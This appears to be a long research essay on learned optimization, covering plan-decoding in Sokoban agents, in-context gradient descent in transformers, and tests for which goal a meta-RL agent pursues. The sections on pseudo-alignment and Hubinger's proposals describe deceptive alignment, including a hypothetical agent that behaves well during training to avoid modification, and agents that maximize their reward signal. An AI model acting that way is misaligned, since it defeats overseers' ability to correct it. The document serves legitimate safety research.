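Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, asking whether the agent coped with new levels, learned from little data and made good use of extra time. They did not try to settle how it worked internally. FAR AI, a safety research organization in Berkeley, released an open copy of the network in 2024 and already called it a mesa-optimizer in its forum announcement, *Pacing Outside the Box*. A reader asked how anyone knew that the network used the extra time to search, rather than to extract more complex features from the board as a deeper feedforward network would.

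### Reading plans from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this type. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

For each square of the board, they asked whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would push next. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They recorded the agent's play in 3,000 levels and trained a linear probe to predict the answers from the network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. The simplest probe read only the 32 memory values that one layer held for that square. Its 160 parameters were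 too few to compute much of a plan on their own. It predicted future pushes far better than a similar probe that read the board instead. Probes for the agent's own movements gave the same result.

Together, the probe's predictions for all squares look like a route map. In the first steps of a level, Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Sometimes the network traced an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait for five steps, its plans matched its later actions better as the extra computation went on.

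A probe can find information that a network never uses. Mikulik and colleagues had run into this problem when they recovered an ideal player's statistics from untrained networks. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the agent's plans and watched what it did. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading along the long route at the start of that route. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with random patterns of similar strength as a control.

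| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, so the 56.2 percent for boxes in the first layer is weak evidence. The other figures are hard to explain unless the agent acts on these representations. During training, the agent also began to form readable plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from waiting.

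These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on FAR AI's copy of the network, using difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the change in 49 percent of cases. It tended not to follow changes that would have left the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5 percent of cases. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

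In the same study, six waiting steps raised this network's success rate by 4.7 percent, close to the original finding. Waiting helped because, in levels the agent could solve only after waiting, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

The agent sometimes gave itself more time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan grew by 2.0 squares per step during a circle and by 1.4 at comparable moments outside one. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. Training had apparently taught the agent to stall until its plan was ready.

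Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search explicitly. Like Hubinger and colleagues, they used "search" only for a process that compares several candidate plans, partial or complete. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and they could not decode a value for each plan. The amount of waiting a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

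### How the network builds a plan

A year later, an overlapping team examined the weights and reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's three layers together have 96 output values for each square, and 59 of these hold parts of a plan. For example, one value is high at a square if a box there will go right.

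The network starts a route when connections from the input activate a few squares next to boxes and targets. Recurrent connections then extend the route from these squares. A high "right" value at one square raises the "right" value at the next square along, and separate connections extend the route backwards from a target. Other connections let the route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so it usually continues straight where it can.

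Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The connections that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the last few moves and lets an alternative form. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. Finally, when two routes lead from the same square in different directions, their values suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

Several experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 plan values from carrying information between moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 values reduced it by 10.5 percent. In a level designed with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the route-extending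 connections by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board. The main analysis concerns one network, but the same mechanisms appeared in four others trained from different random seeds.

This largely answers the forum reader's question. The extra rounds do extract more complex features from the board, and those features are pieces of candidate routes. In the level with two routes, the network represented competing plans at the same time and chose between them, which undermines one reason for the earlier doubt.

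Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The claim is convincing about search, since the network generates alternatives, discards those that fail and keeps one. The network fits the 2019 definition's second requirement, an explicitly represented objective, less well. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the plan values to a value function, an estimate of future reward, but these values do not fall as a route gets longer, even though every step reduces the reward. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect to the target first, and a small bias in the weights settles ties. It therefore compares routes by activation strength, and nobody has found any part of it that calculates the reward a complete plan would earn.

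The description is also incomplete, since 21 of the 96 values had no clear interpretation. The search is specialized, because the network's memory mirrors the board and its connections between neighbouring squares suit a game in which things move one square at a time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feedforward network and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. FAR AI's copy also has 1.29 million parameters, about 130 times as many as Wang and colleagues' bandit network, so finding search in it gives little reason to expect search in the bandit network.

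*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) decodes plans from other recurrent Sokoban networks. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at the start of a level than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and solved almost as many levels. It seems to have continued its planning from one move to the next.

The other study is a replication by AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans, without showing them the results of Bush and colleagues (2025) or giving them internet access. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 parts into which Du and Chung had divided those results. The teams were better at decoding plans than at altering them, and they missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. Chung also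 co-wrote the 2025 paper, and that paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents. But other research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20 percent of the findings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers provide nearly the opposite case, a learning procedure without any search for actions. A transformer processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, through layers of attention. In an attention layer, each item has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The layer compares an item's query with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. Large language models can learn a new task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Attention can produce this effect by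 carrying out gradient descent.

Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and the transformer has to predict the matching y. Each x may be a list of several numbers. A simple learner would assume that y = w·x and adjust w to reduce the squared error

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new input is therefore

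w·x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

A simplified attention layer computes the same thing if the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x and the values are ηyᵢ. The layer never stores w. A second layer can take the next step if the first has also subtracted its prediction from each yᵢ, leaving only the errors to learn from.

Each layer of the network takes the place of a training step. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the first layer predicts 3 for x = 3, the second predicts 4.5, and the third predicts 5.25. The right answer is 6, and each further layer halves the remaining error.

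In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues described a construction of this kind and reported strong evidence that training finds it. The evidence came from attention-only transformers trained on simple regression problems like the one above. Deeper networks used an accelerated variant of gradient descent called GD++.

Von Oswald and a partly different team extended the idea to sequence prediction in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They hypothesize that a transformer trained to predict the next item builds a small model of the current sequence and, at each point, improves it by gradient steps on an objective that measures how well it fits the sequence so far. They call this process "mesa-optimization", a term from Hubinger and colleagues, because no designer programmed the small model or its learning rule.

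Other researchers dispute which rule such networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example above, such a method would divide Σxᵢyᵢ = 10 by Σxᵢ² = 5 to get the correct w = 2 in one step. Gradient descent with enough layers gives the same final answer, as would a Bayesian player with enough noise-free examples. The final predictions do not distinguish the methods, so researchers have to compare progress from layer to layer.

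A more serious objection is that the evidence for gradient descent may not extend to ordinary language models. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn and colleagues point out that a transformer needs particular parameter settings to run such an algorithm, and proving that these settings exist does not show that training reaches them. The experimental evidence they cite comes from transformers trained on random linear regression problems. Language models are trained on text, and their attention transforms the match between query and key in a way that the simple construction omits. Dai and colleagues nevertheless proposed in 2023 that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent when they learn from examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) cites both this proposal and a paper whose title questions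 whether pretrained transformers really do so. Gradient descent remains a hypothesis about in-context learning in pretrained language models, with much weaker support than in networks trained on regression.

Researchers found a learning rule in the regression networks. Like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, it does not clearly count as search, because the layers do not need to compare different values of w. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that these transformers optimize a regression loss but do not regard this as agentic behaviour, because the procedure only improves predictions.

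### A reinforcement learning rule in attention layers

The same arithmetic covers at least one reinforcement learning rule. Temporal-difference learning estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Suppose an agent moves from a state described by the numbers x to one described by x′ and receives a reward r. The error in its estimate is

δ = r + γ w·x′ − w·x,

where γ is the discount factor. The rule then adds ηδx to w.

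An attention layer can apply this rule to a whole list of recorded moves at once. For each move i, let the key be xᵢ, the value δᵢ and the query xᵢ − γxᵢ′. The layer then changes every error to

δᵢ − η Σⱼ δⱼ xⱼ·(xᵢ − γxᵢ′),

which is exactly what the error becomes after one update of w using all the moves. Further layers repeat the update. A transformer with suitable weights could therefore improve its estimates of future reward in its activations, as the recurrent networks did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

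Ahn and colleagues' caution applies here too, because this derivation shows only that suitable weights exist. The rule also only predicts reward, so an agent would need something else to choose its actions. It raises another difficulty for the 2019 definition. Temporal-difference updates are not, in general, gradient steps on any fixed loss, so a network could contain a precise and effective learning rule without having an objective that the rule minimizes.

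### Larger agents that adapt

These studies examined mechanisms in fairly small networks. Work on much more capable agents has followed the 2016 recipe more closely but mostly measures behaviour. The clearest example is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Hoppmann and Scholz place it at the end of a line of memory-based agents that begins with RL². The techniques they say made the larger scale possible include an automated curriculum, which selects training tasks as the agent improves, and distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an earlier one.

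The main test used 30 hand-designed tasks that AdA had not been trained on. AdA and a group of human players attempted each task several times. Both improved, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human players', especially over the first few attempts. Duan and colleagues' maze agent, by contrast, stopped getting faster after its second run. One version of the comparison rescales the scores by the best result of each type of player, so it shows how quickly each type improved but not which played better.

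AdA shows that a trained agent can adapt within a lifetime on tasks far more varied than bandits. But rising scores are not enough to establish that the agent uses search or a particular learning rule.

Some language models trained by reinforcement learning resemble the networks of 2016 more closely than others. While a model writes an answer, its weights are fixed and its context holds everything it has read and written, much as the memory of a recurrent network summarizes a lifetime. If each problem allows only one attempt, training rewards good reasoning within that attempt. The objective matches that of Duan and colleagues only if the model gets several attempts at the same problem, sees how the earlier ones turned out and is rewarded for the total. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that once required specially designed training, and that it is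 hard to tell how far these abilities are genuine meta-learning.

A language model may search for a solution in its written reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, sometimes stops to correct itself as it reasons. A model that writes down two approaches, compares them and keeps the better one has carried out a search that anyone can read. However, readers cannot tell from the text whether the model's activations contained a plan before it began to write.

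*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to test this by decoding a plan from an agent's activations just before it starts reasoning and again just before its first action. The decoder has to predict all the actions at once. If it predicted them one at a time, it could infer later actions from its earlier guesses, and the plan might come from the decoder rather than the agent. Such experiments must deal with far larger networks than the Sokoban agent, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally.

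## Which goal the inner learner pursues

A learned optimizer creates a new safety problem only if its own objective, the mesa-objective, can differ from the base objective, which here is the expected reward over a lifetime. If a trained network searches for actions that score well on the base objective, any harm it does comes from that objective, which programmers wrote and can rewrite. The 2019 paper is about a network that searches using a different objective, which nobody wrote and which agreed with the base objective only during training.

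### Objectives that agree only during training

The training algorithm judges a network by the rewards its actions earn, whatever process inside the network chose them. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as one maximization inside another. Training looks for the weights θ that maximize

E[O_base(π_θ)],

where O_base is the base objective and π_θ is the network's policy. The mesa-optimizer in turn arrives at π_θ by maximizing its own objective, O_mesa. The mesa-objective affects the selection only through the policy it produces, so if two mesa-objectives lead to the same actions on all the training tasks, their rewards give training no basis for choosing between them.

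A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably on other data. It is robustly aligned if the two also agree in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes are red, so an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red produces the same scores. In new mazes with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to the blue door, or it may fail to get anywhere. Safety researchers worry about a third outcome, in which the agent keeps its skill at navigating and uses it to go efficiently to the red objects instead.

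Training can fail to separate two objectives even when the data distinguish them. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on whether the lamp is on. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight behave identically and earn the same reward. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but selection based only on the agents' output cannot favor one agent over the other.

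Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training might favour the wrong objective because a proxy can take less computation to pursue than the intended objective. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people care about food and pain, which they can detect directly. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

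### Three ways to use the reward input

The agent in the maze sees doors and colours but not its score, whereas a meta-RL agent receives its last reward as an input. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a base objective can enter a network. Training can build it into the network's own objective (internalization), or the network can learn about it from its inputs and include it in its model of the world (modeling). Modeling leaves open what the network's own objective is. The reward input makes modeling unusually easy and allows at least three accounts of what a meta-RL agent pursues.

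The inner learner could be a *signal maximizer*, which tries to make the numbers on its reward input as high as possible. A device that fed high numbers into that input would fully satisfy the learner's objective, whatever happened in the game.

The inner learner could be a *payout maximizer*. Its objective, fixed in the weights by training, would then be about the game itself, such as pulling arms that pay out. It would use the numbers on the reward input only as evidence about which arm is good.

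The inner learner could instead represent no objective. For example, nothing in the tally rule for the two-armed bandit represents reward as something to achieve. Such a network still has what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, which is the objective that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would assign to it. But every system has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, so having one does not show that the network represents an objective.

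The compact-rule account has the most support for the bandit networks, since nobody has found a search in them. A rule can still steer towards high signals or towards high payouts, and in a new situation these could lead to different choices.

The first account sounds true by definition because the phrase "reinforcement learning agent" is ambiguous. It can mean an agent trained by reinforcement learning or an agent that tries to maximize reward. The networks of 2016 were trained by reinforcement learning, but whether they also try to maximize reward is an empirical question.

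The published experiments do not show which goal the inner learner pursues. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance, but all three kinds of network need that input to identify the better arm. Their eleven-armed bandit is more suggestive, because the network had to use the informative arm's payout as information about the task. To make learning easier, Wang and colleagues also gave each possible payout its own input line instead of presenting it as a quantity. Nothing in the input marked a payout of 5 as larger than one of 0.2, so any ranking of the payouts had to come from training. However, a signal maximizer would also use the information from the informative arm, because it leads to four payouts of 5.

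### A wrong belief can look like a wrong goal

An agent that does badly on a new task may have the right objective but a mistaken view of the task. This description fits Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments, in which agents trained on arms with linked reward probabilities (p₁ = 1 − p₂) transferred poorly to independent arms. The researchers suggest that this training produced a policy that relied on the link.

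An ideal player can go wrong with this assumption. Suppose it believes that p₁ = 1 − p₂ and that every value of p₁ is equally likely. It then needs only the tally k from the earlier examples, and it pulls the first arm unless k is negative.

Now the player faces arms that give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and it starts on the first. After six wins and four misses, k is 2, and the player estimates the first arm's reward rate at 7/12, or about 0.58. By its assumption, the second arm's rate must then be about 0.42, although the player has never pulled that arm. More pulls of the first arm only strengthen this conclusion. If the player settles there, it loses an average of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 rewards per pull, or about 30 in 100 pulls.

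In endless play, the standard formula for such a random walk gives the player a 36 percent chance of settling permanently on the first arm, which is the worse one. While the player is on that arm, k rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. If early misses push the player onto the second arm, k falls with probability 0.9, so the player usually stays there. The true rates of the two arms add up to 1.5, which the player's assumptions rule out.

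This player seeks reward throughout, and an experimenter could confirm it by forcing a few pulls of the second arm. After the six wins and four misses, three wins in a row on the second arm change k from 2 to −1, and the player switches to that arm. The same wins would not change the choice of an agent whose goal was to pull the first arm. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that a robustly aligned system may still make mistakes with bad results. They add that a network can take in information about the base objective as part of its prior over tasks without any effect on its own objective. The linked-arms assumption is such a prior, so the transfer failure is not evidence of pseudo-alignment.

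The same doubt applies to the maze example. An agent that heads for red objects may value redness, or it may value doors and recognize them by their colour. Giving the agent its reward as an input would help to separate the two, because an agent that seeks doors could notice that red objects no longer bring a reward and try something else. But it could do this only if it had learned that colour can mislead. If colour was a perfect guide in every training lifetime, the agent may treat it as certain, as the bandit player treats the link between the arms, and keep visiting red objects even though its goal is to reach doors.

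### Hubinger's proposals of 2019

Three months after the paper on learned optimization, one of its authors listed experiments that might put its ideas to the test. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, made five main proposals:

- "Reward side-channels": give an agent its last reward as an input during training, then alter that input at test time and see which reward it pursues.
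- "Cross-episodic objectives": give an agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode and see whether it uses it.
- "Objective unidentifiability": train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where they differ.
- "Zero-shot objectives": let a language model act in an environment, infer an objective from its behaviour and measure how coherent that objective is.
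- "Robust reward learning": train a planning agent that predicts rewards, and check whether training on inputs chosen to expose its errors brings its objective closer to the true reward.

Hubinger's first proposal was to use an agent with a memory, such as an LSTM, that receives the reward from the previous step. Wang and colleagues had built almost exactly this in 2016, three years earlier. Hubinger wanted to compare it with an agent that receives no reward input and with one that sees the reward for each action in advance. He also suggested adding noise to the reward input or replacing it with some function of the reward.

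The aim was to find out whether networks tend to internalize their objective or to refer to something in their environment. In a comment below the post, Hubinger predicted that a network that has purely internalized its objective would either keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both, while a network that relies purely on modeling would fail on the old reward and succeed on the new one. He considered the modeling result the interesting one because modeling can lead to opposite outcomes. Training might make the network's objective point to whatever its model represents as the base objective, which would be a form of alignment. Or the network might keep an objective of its own and serve the base objective only to avoid being modified, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

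The post reports no results, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the experiment as he described it. The closest precedent predates the proposal. In a 2018 simulation of dopamine experiments, Wang and colleagues altered a reward-related input to a network with frozen weights, and the network's preferences shifted. However, they were studying how dopamine might affect choices in rats, and the shift does not show which goal the network was pursuing.

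### Why inverting the signal is not enough

The simplest version of Hubinger's test would invert the signal, so that the network receives 0 after a payout of 1 and 1 after a payout of 0. In a bandit where arm A pays out with probability 0.75 and arm B with probability 0.25, the network would then receive a 1 after about a quarter of its pulls of A and three quarters of its pulls of B.

A signal maximizer will move to B, where the numbers are higher. A payout maximizer will also move to B, because a 1 meant a payout in every lifetime it has experienced, so its evidence favors B. The tally rule picks B as well. No network's behavior here can reveal which goal it has, because its inputs have exactly the same probabilities as in an ordinary lifetime in which B really is the better arm. A frozen network that plays well in ordinary lifetimes must therefore fail here. By Hubinger's criterion, the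 result would count as modeling, since the network fails on the old reward and succeeds on the new one, but it would not be evidence about the network's goal.

The same difficulty arises beyond this bandit. If the signal equalled the payout in every training lifetime, then after any history that could occur in training, the expected future signal equals the expected future payout. An ideal signal maximizer and an ideal payout maximizer therefore agree on the value of every action. They can differ only after histories that could not occur in training, where even an agent with a known goal may behave unpredictably.

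Hubinger's test works better in tasks where the agent has other evidence about what earns reward. In a maze with a visible target, an agent could keep going to the target even though the altered signal no longer rewards it. That would be evidence that the agent isn't maximizing the signal. But if the agent abandons the target, it may have inferred that the target has moved or the rules have changed, which is sensible for a network trained on changing tasks.

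A study of mice shows how experimenters can separate the two roles of reward. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice on a two-step task in which two reward ports replaced the states S and T. When one port was likely to give a reward, the other was not. A reward at one port lowered the dopamine response when the mouse next reached the other port, so the mice had learned that the ports were linked. Rewards strongly affected what the mice chose next, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not change later choices. The researchers conclude that rewards can influence choices through the information they carry about the state of the world, independently of the dopamine signal they produce.

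A model reproduced the result using one network that learned to predict observations and another part that learned values from reward prediction errors. A meta-RL network learns from reward how to use its memory, so the finding does not apply to it directly, but the same method can be used to test it by changing how rewarding an outcome is while keeping the outcome's information the same.

### A test that could separate the two goals

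In a design not taken from any of these papers, a network plays two-armed bandits and can see a lamp. Its reward input is the payout, plus 1 whenever the lamp is on, but the training algorithm counts only the payout.

In most training lifetimes, one arm pays with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, and the lamp comes on at random in half the rounds. To play well, the network must learn to treat an input of 1 as a payout when the lamp is off and a miss when it is on.

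A flag marks the remaining lifetimes, in which both arms give a reward with probability 0.5. One arm, chosen at random for each lifetime, turns on the lamp every time it is pulled, and the other never does. The network earns the same average reward whichever arm it pulls, so training doesn't reinforce a preference between them.

The experimenter then freezes the weights and records which arm the network chooses in the flagged lifetimes. The signal averages 1.5 on the lamp arm and 0.5 on the other. A signal maximizer will find the lamp arm and stay with it, while a payout maximizer gains nothing by choosing it over the other. Both kinds of network can estimate the arms correctly, and the test uses only situations that occurred in training, so neither a mistaken prior nor an unfamiliar input can explain a difference in their choices.

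A preference for the lamp arm could still have less interesting explanations. The network might not have learned to subtract the bonus, and so treats the lamp as a payout. If so, in ordinary lifetimes it would tend to repeat any pull that happened to coincide with the lamp. Or it might have developed a habit of choosing whichever arm turns on the lamp. To check for this habit, the experimenter could train other networks with a lamp that subtracts 1 from the signal. Networks that maximize the signal should avoid the lamp arm in that version, whereas there is no reason to expect a habit of following the lamp to reverse. Since these networks vary with their random seed, each version would need many training runs.

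A consistent preference for higher signals would be fairly strong evidence that a network is guided by the signal. The absence of a preference would be weaker evidence for a payout maximizer, because most training lifetimes teach the network to disregard the lamp, and it may carry that habit over to the flagged ones. The test also cannot show that a network represents either goal, since a stored rule could produce either result. To show that, researchers would have to find a prediction of the signal or the payout in the activations and alter it, as they did with plans in the Sokoban networks.

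### An incentive that training was supposed to hide

Hubinger's cross-episode proposal concerns the span of time over which an agent pursues reward. This span matters because deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond the next change to the weights. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid while training rewards corner A. The agent makes five runs, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and B on the other three, it reaches B three times. An agent that cared only about the current run would have no reason to wait.

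Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a closely related question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their experiments used learners that can improve their future results by changing the data they will receive, an effect called auto-induced distributional shift. A learner has an incentive to do this whenever it would raise performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not acquire the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. The experiments tested whether adding a second level of learning can reveal a hidden incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

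The outer level was population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. Every T steps, it copies the weights and settings of the strongest 20 percent to the weakest 20 percent. It also randomly varies the settings, including the learning rate. The inner level learned through ordinary weight changes, not in the activations of a recurrent network.

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

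| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the reward in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the present reward should matter and the agent should learn to defect. They counted cooperation as failure because it meant the agent had found the incentive they wanted to hide.

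A little algebra shows how the two levels can conflict. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability c earns, on average,

c − c/2 − 1/2

per round. The first term comes from the previous action and the second from the present one. The inner algorithm takes the previous action as given, so it sees only the cost c/2 and pushes c towards 0. Population-based training compares whole agents, and their rewards include the benefit of having cooperated before. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −0.5, so the cooperator's weights spread through the population.

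Agents almost never failed the test without the outer level. With the outer level added, large populations often failed by learning to cooperate, and short intervals made failure more likely. Agents failed even when the interval T was 1, so that the outer level used only a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and that the outer level exploits this correlation. When they replaced population-based training with an outer level that maximized the summed reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for T above 1.

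Failure also occurred without an outer level of learning. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Such a learner usually repeats its last action, so its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from rounds with a reward of 0, and its estimate for defecting comes mostly from rounds with a reward of −0.5.

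The supervised test gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero if it ignored any effect on later numbers. But predicting above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error each time, but lowers the total error if the other number's variance is larger than that. Ordinary training produced learners that did not exploit this effect, while population-based training often produced learners that sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other predictable.

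As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, which they call context swapping. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent then benefits from the cooperation of the previous occupant of its environment, while its own cooperation only lowers its reward. Its average reward becomes c′ − c/2 − 1/2, where c measures its own cooperation and c′ the previous occupant's, so selection favours defection again. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those obtained without an outer level, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in one setting with ten learners and T = 1.

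Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news site. A recommender predicts which kind of article each visitor will click and puts that kind at the top. Seeing an article increases the visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors who like what they see become more likely to return. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. In 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts only above 60 percent accuracy, and smaller ones at low accuracy. Context swapping did not work well here. Some shift was guaranteed in this environment,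 so the experiment shows only how much the outer level added.

These experiments show that the choice of training method can change what a system steers towards even when its score stays the same. They are not evidence of a mesa-objective, because the policy in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, which is too simple to contain an objective or a search. The incentive came from the outer level, which selected agents by rewards that depended on their earlier actions. A reader of Hubinger's post had similarly argued, about his cross-episode proposal, that an agent which maximizes reward across episodes may be doing just what its training scheme selected for. Hubinger agreed that this could be seen as a flaw in the base objective, but considered it an important safety concern either way.

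The networks of 2016 had no incentive to give up reward in one lifetime for more in the next, because nothing a network did in one lifetime could improve its reward in the next. The experimenters did want networks to make this trade within a lifetime, as in the first pull of the eleven-armed bandit. An experimenter could create the forbidden incentive between lifetimes just by letting the last pull of one lifetime influence the payout rates in the next, while still training the network on each lifetime separately.

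## Whether these systems were usable testbeds by 2018

A good testbed for learned optimization would meet five criteria. It would show the phenomenon reliably and take little compute to reproduce. Experimenters would know the right answer in advance and be able to examine and alter the system's internals. There would also be some reason to expect the findings to carry over to larger systems. By the end of 2018, the recurrent networks met most of these criteria as a testbed for inner learning, meaning adaptation while the weights are frozen. They met fewer as a testbed for mesa-optimization, because nobody had shown that they searched or had a goal of their own.

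### Reliability

The simplest tasks gave the most dependable results. All eight networks that Wang and colleagues trained on the 2018 version of the two-step task showed the same pattern of choices. But their 2016 bandit curves average the best 5 of 100 settings, so they do not show how often an ordinary run would succeed.

Training was much less reliable on tasks with images. At best, 43 percent of seeds reached the maximum in the simulated Harlow task, and Duan and colleagues' maze results depended heavily on the starting weights. An experimenter can work with such rates if each run takes little compute. At the 28 percent success rate of the 2018 Harlow networks, getting ten successful networks takes about 36 runs on average. But studying only those ten wouldn't show what training usually produces.

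### Cost, code and reproduction

The published settings allow a rough comparison of how much training the systems took. The figures for Duan and colleagues are the largest number of updates multiplied by the batch size, assuming that the batch size counts single steps.

| Experiment | Recurrent units | Steps of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two-armed bandits | 48 | 2 million |
| Duan and colleagues, bandits | 256 | up to 250 million |
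| Duan and colleagues, random environments | 256 | up to 2.5 billion |
| Duan and colleagues, mazes | 256 | up to 250 million |

The network in the first row has about 10,000 weights. Computing an action takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, and learning from it takes about four more, for a total of 60,000 operations per pull and 120 billion for the whole run. A processor core doing a billion operations per second would finish in two minutes. Real software is slower because, with such a small network, most of the time goes to overhead. At one millisecond per pull, the run would take 33 minutes. Trying 100 settings, as Wang and colleagues did, would then take about 56 hours on one core or 7 hours on eight, so a student with a desktop computer could have done this in 2018.

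The other experiments took far more computation. Duan and colleagues' full-length bandit run had 125 times as many pulls, and their network had about 21 times as many recurrent weights, so it needed some 2,700 times as much arithmetic. At a billion operations per second, that would take nearly four days, not counting the second network they trained to estimate future rewards. For the Harlow task, Wang and colleagues used 32 parallel threads and screens of 84 by 84 pixels. Only the small bandit and two-step experiments took little enough computation for a researcher to run hundreds of variations.

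Much of the necessary software was public. Duan and colleagues built their experiments on TensorFlow and rllab, a reinforcement learning library, and took several baseline algorithms from the TabulaRL package. Wang and colleagues ran their comparisons with PymaBandits, a toolbox of bandit algorithms, and their own scripts. Early in 2017, Arthur Juliani published a TensorFlow implementation of the method with a tutorial, so newcomers did not have to work from the papers alone.

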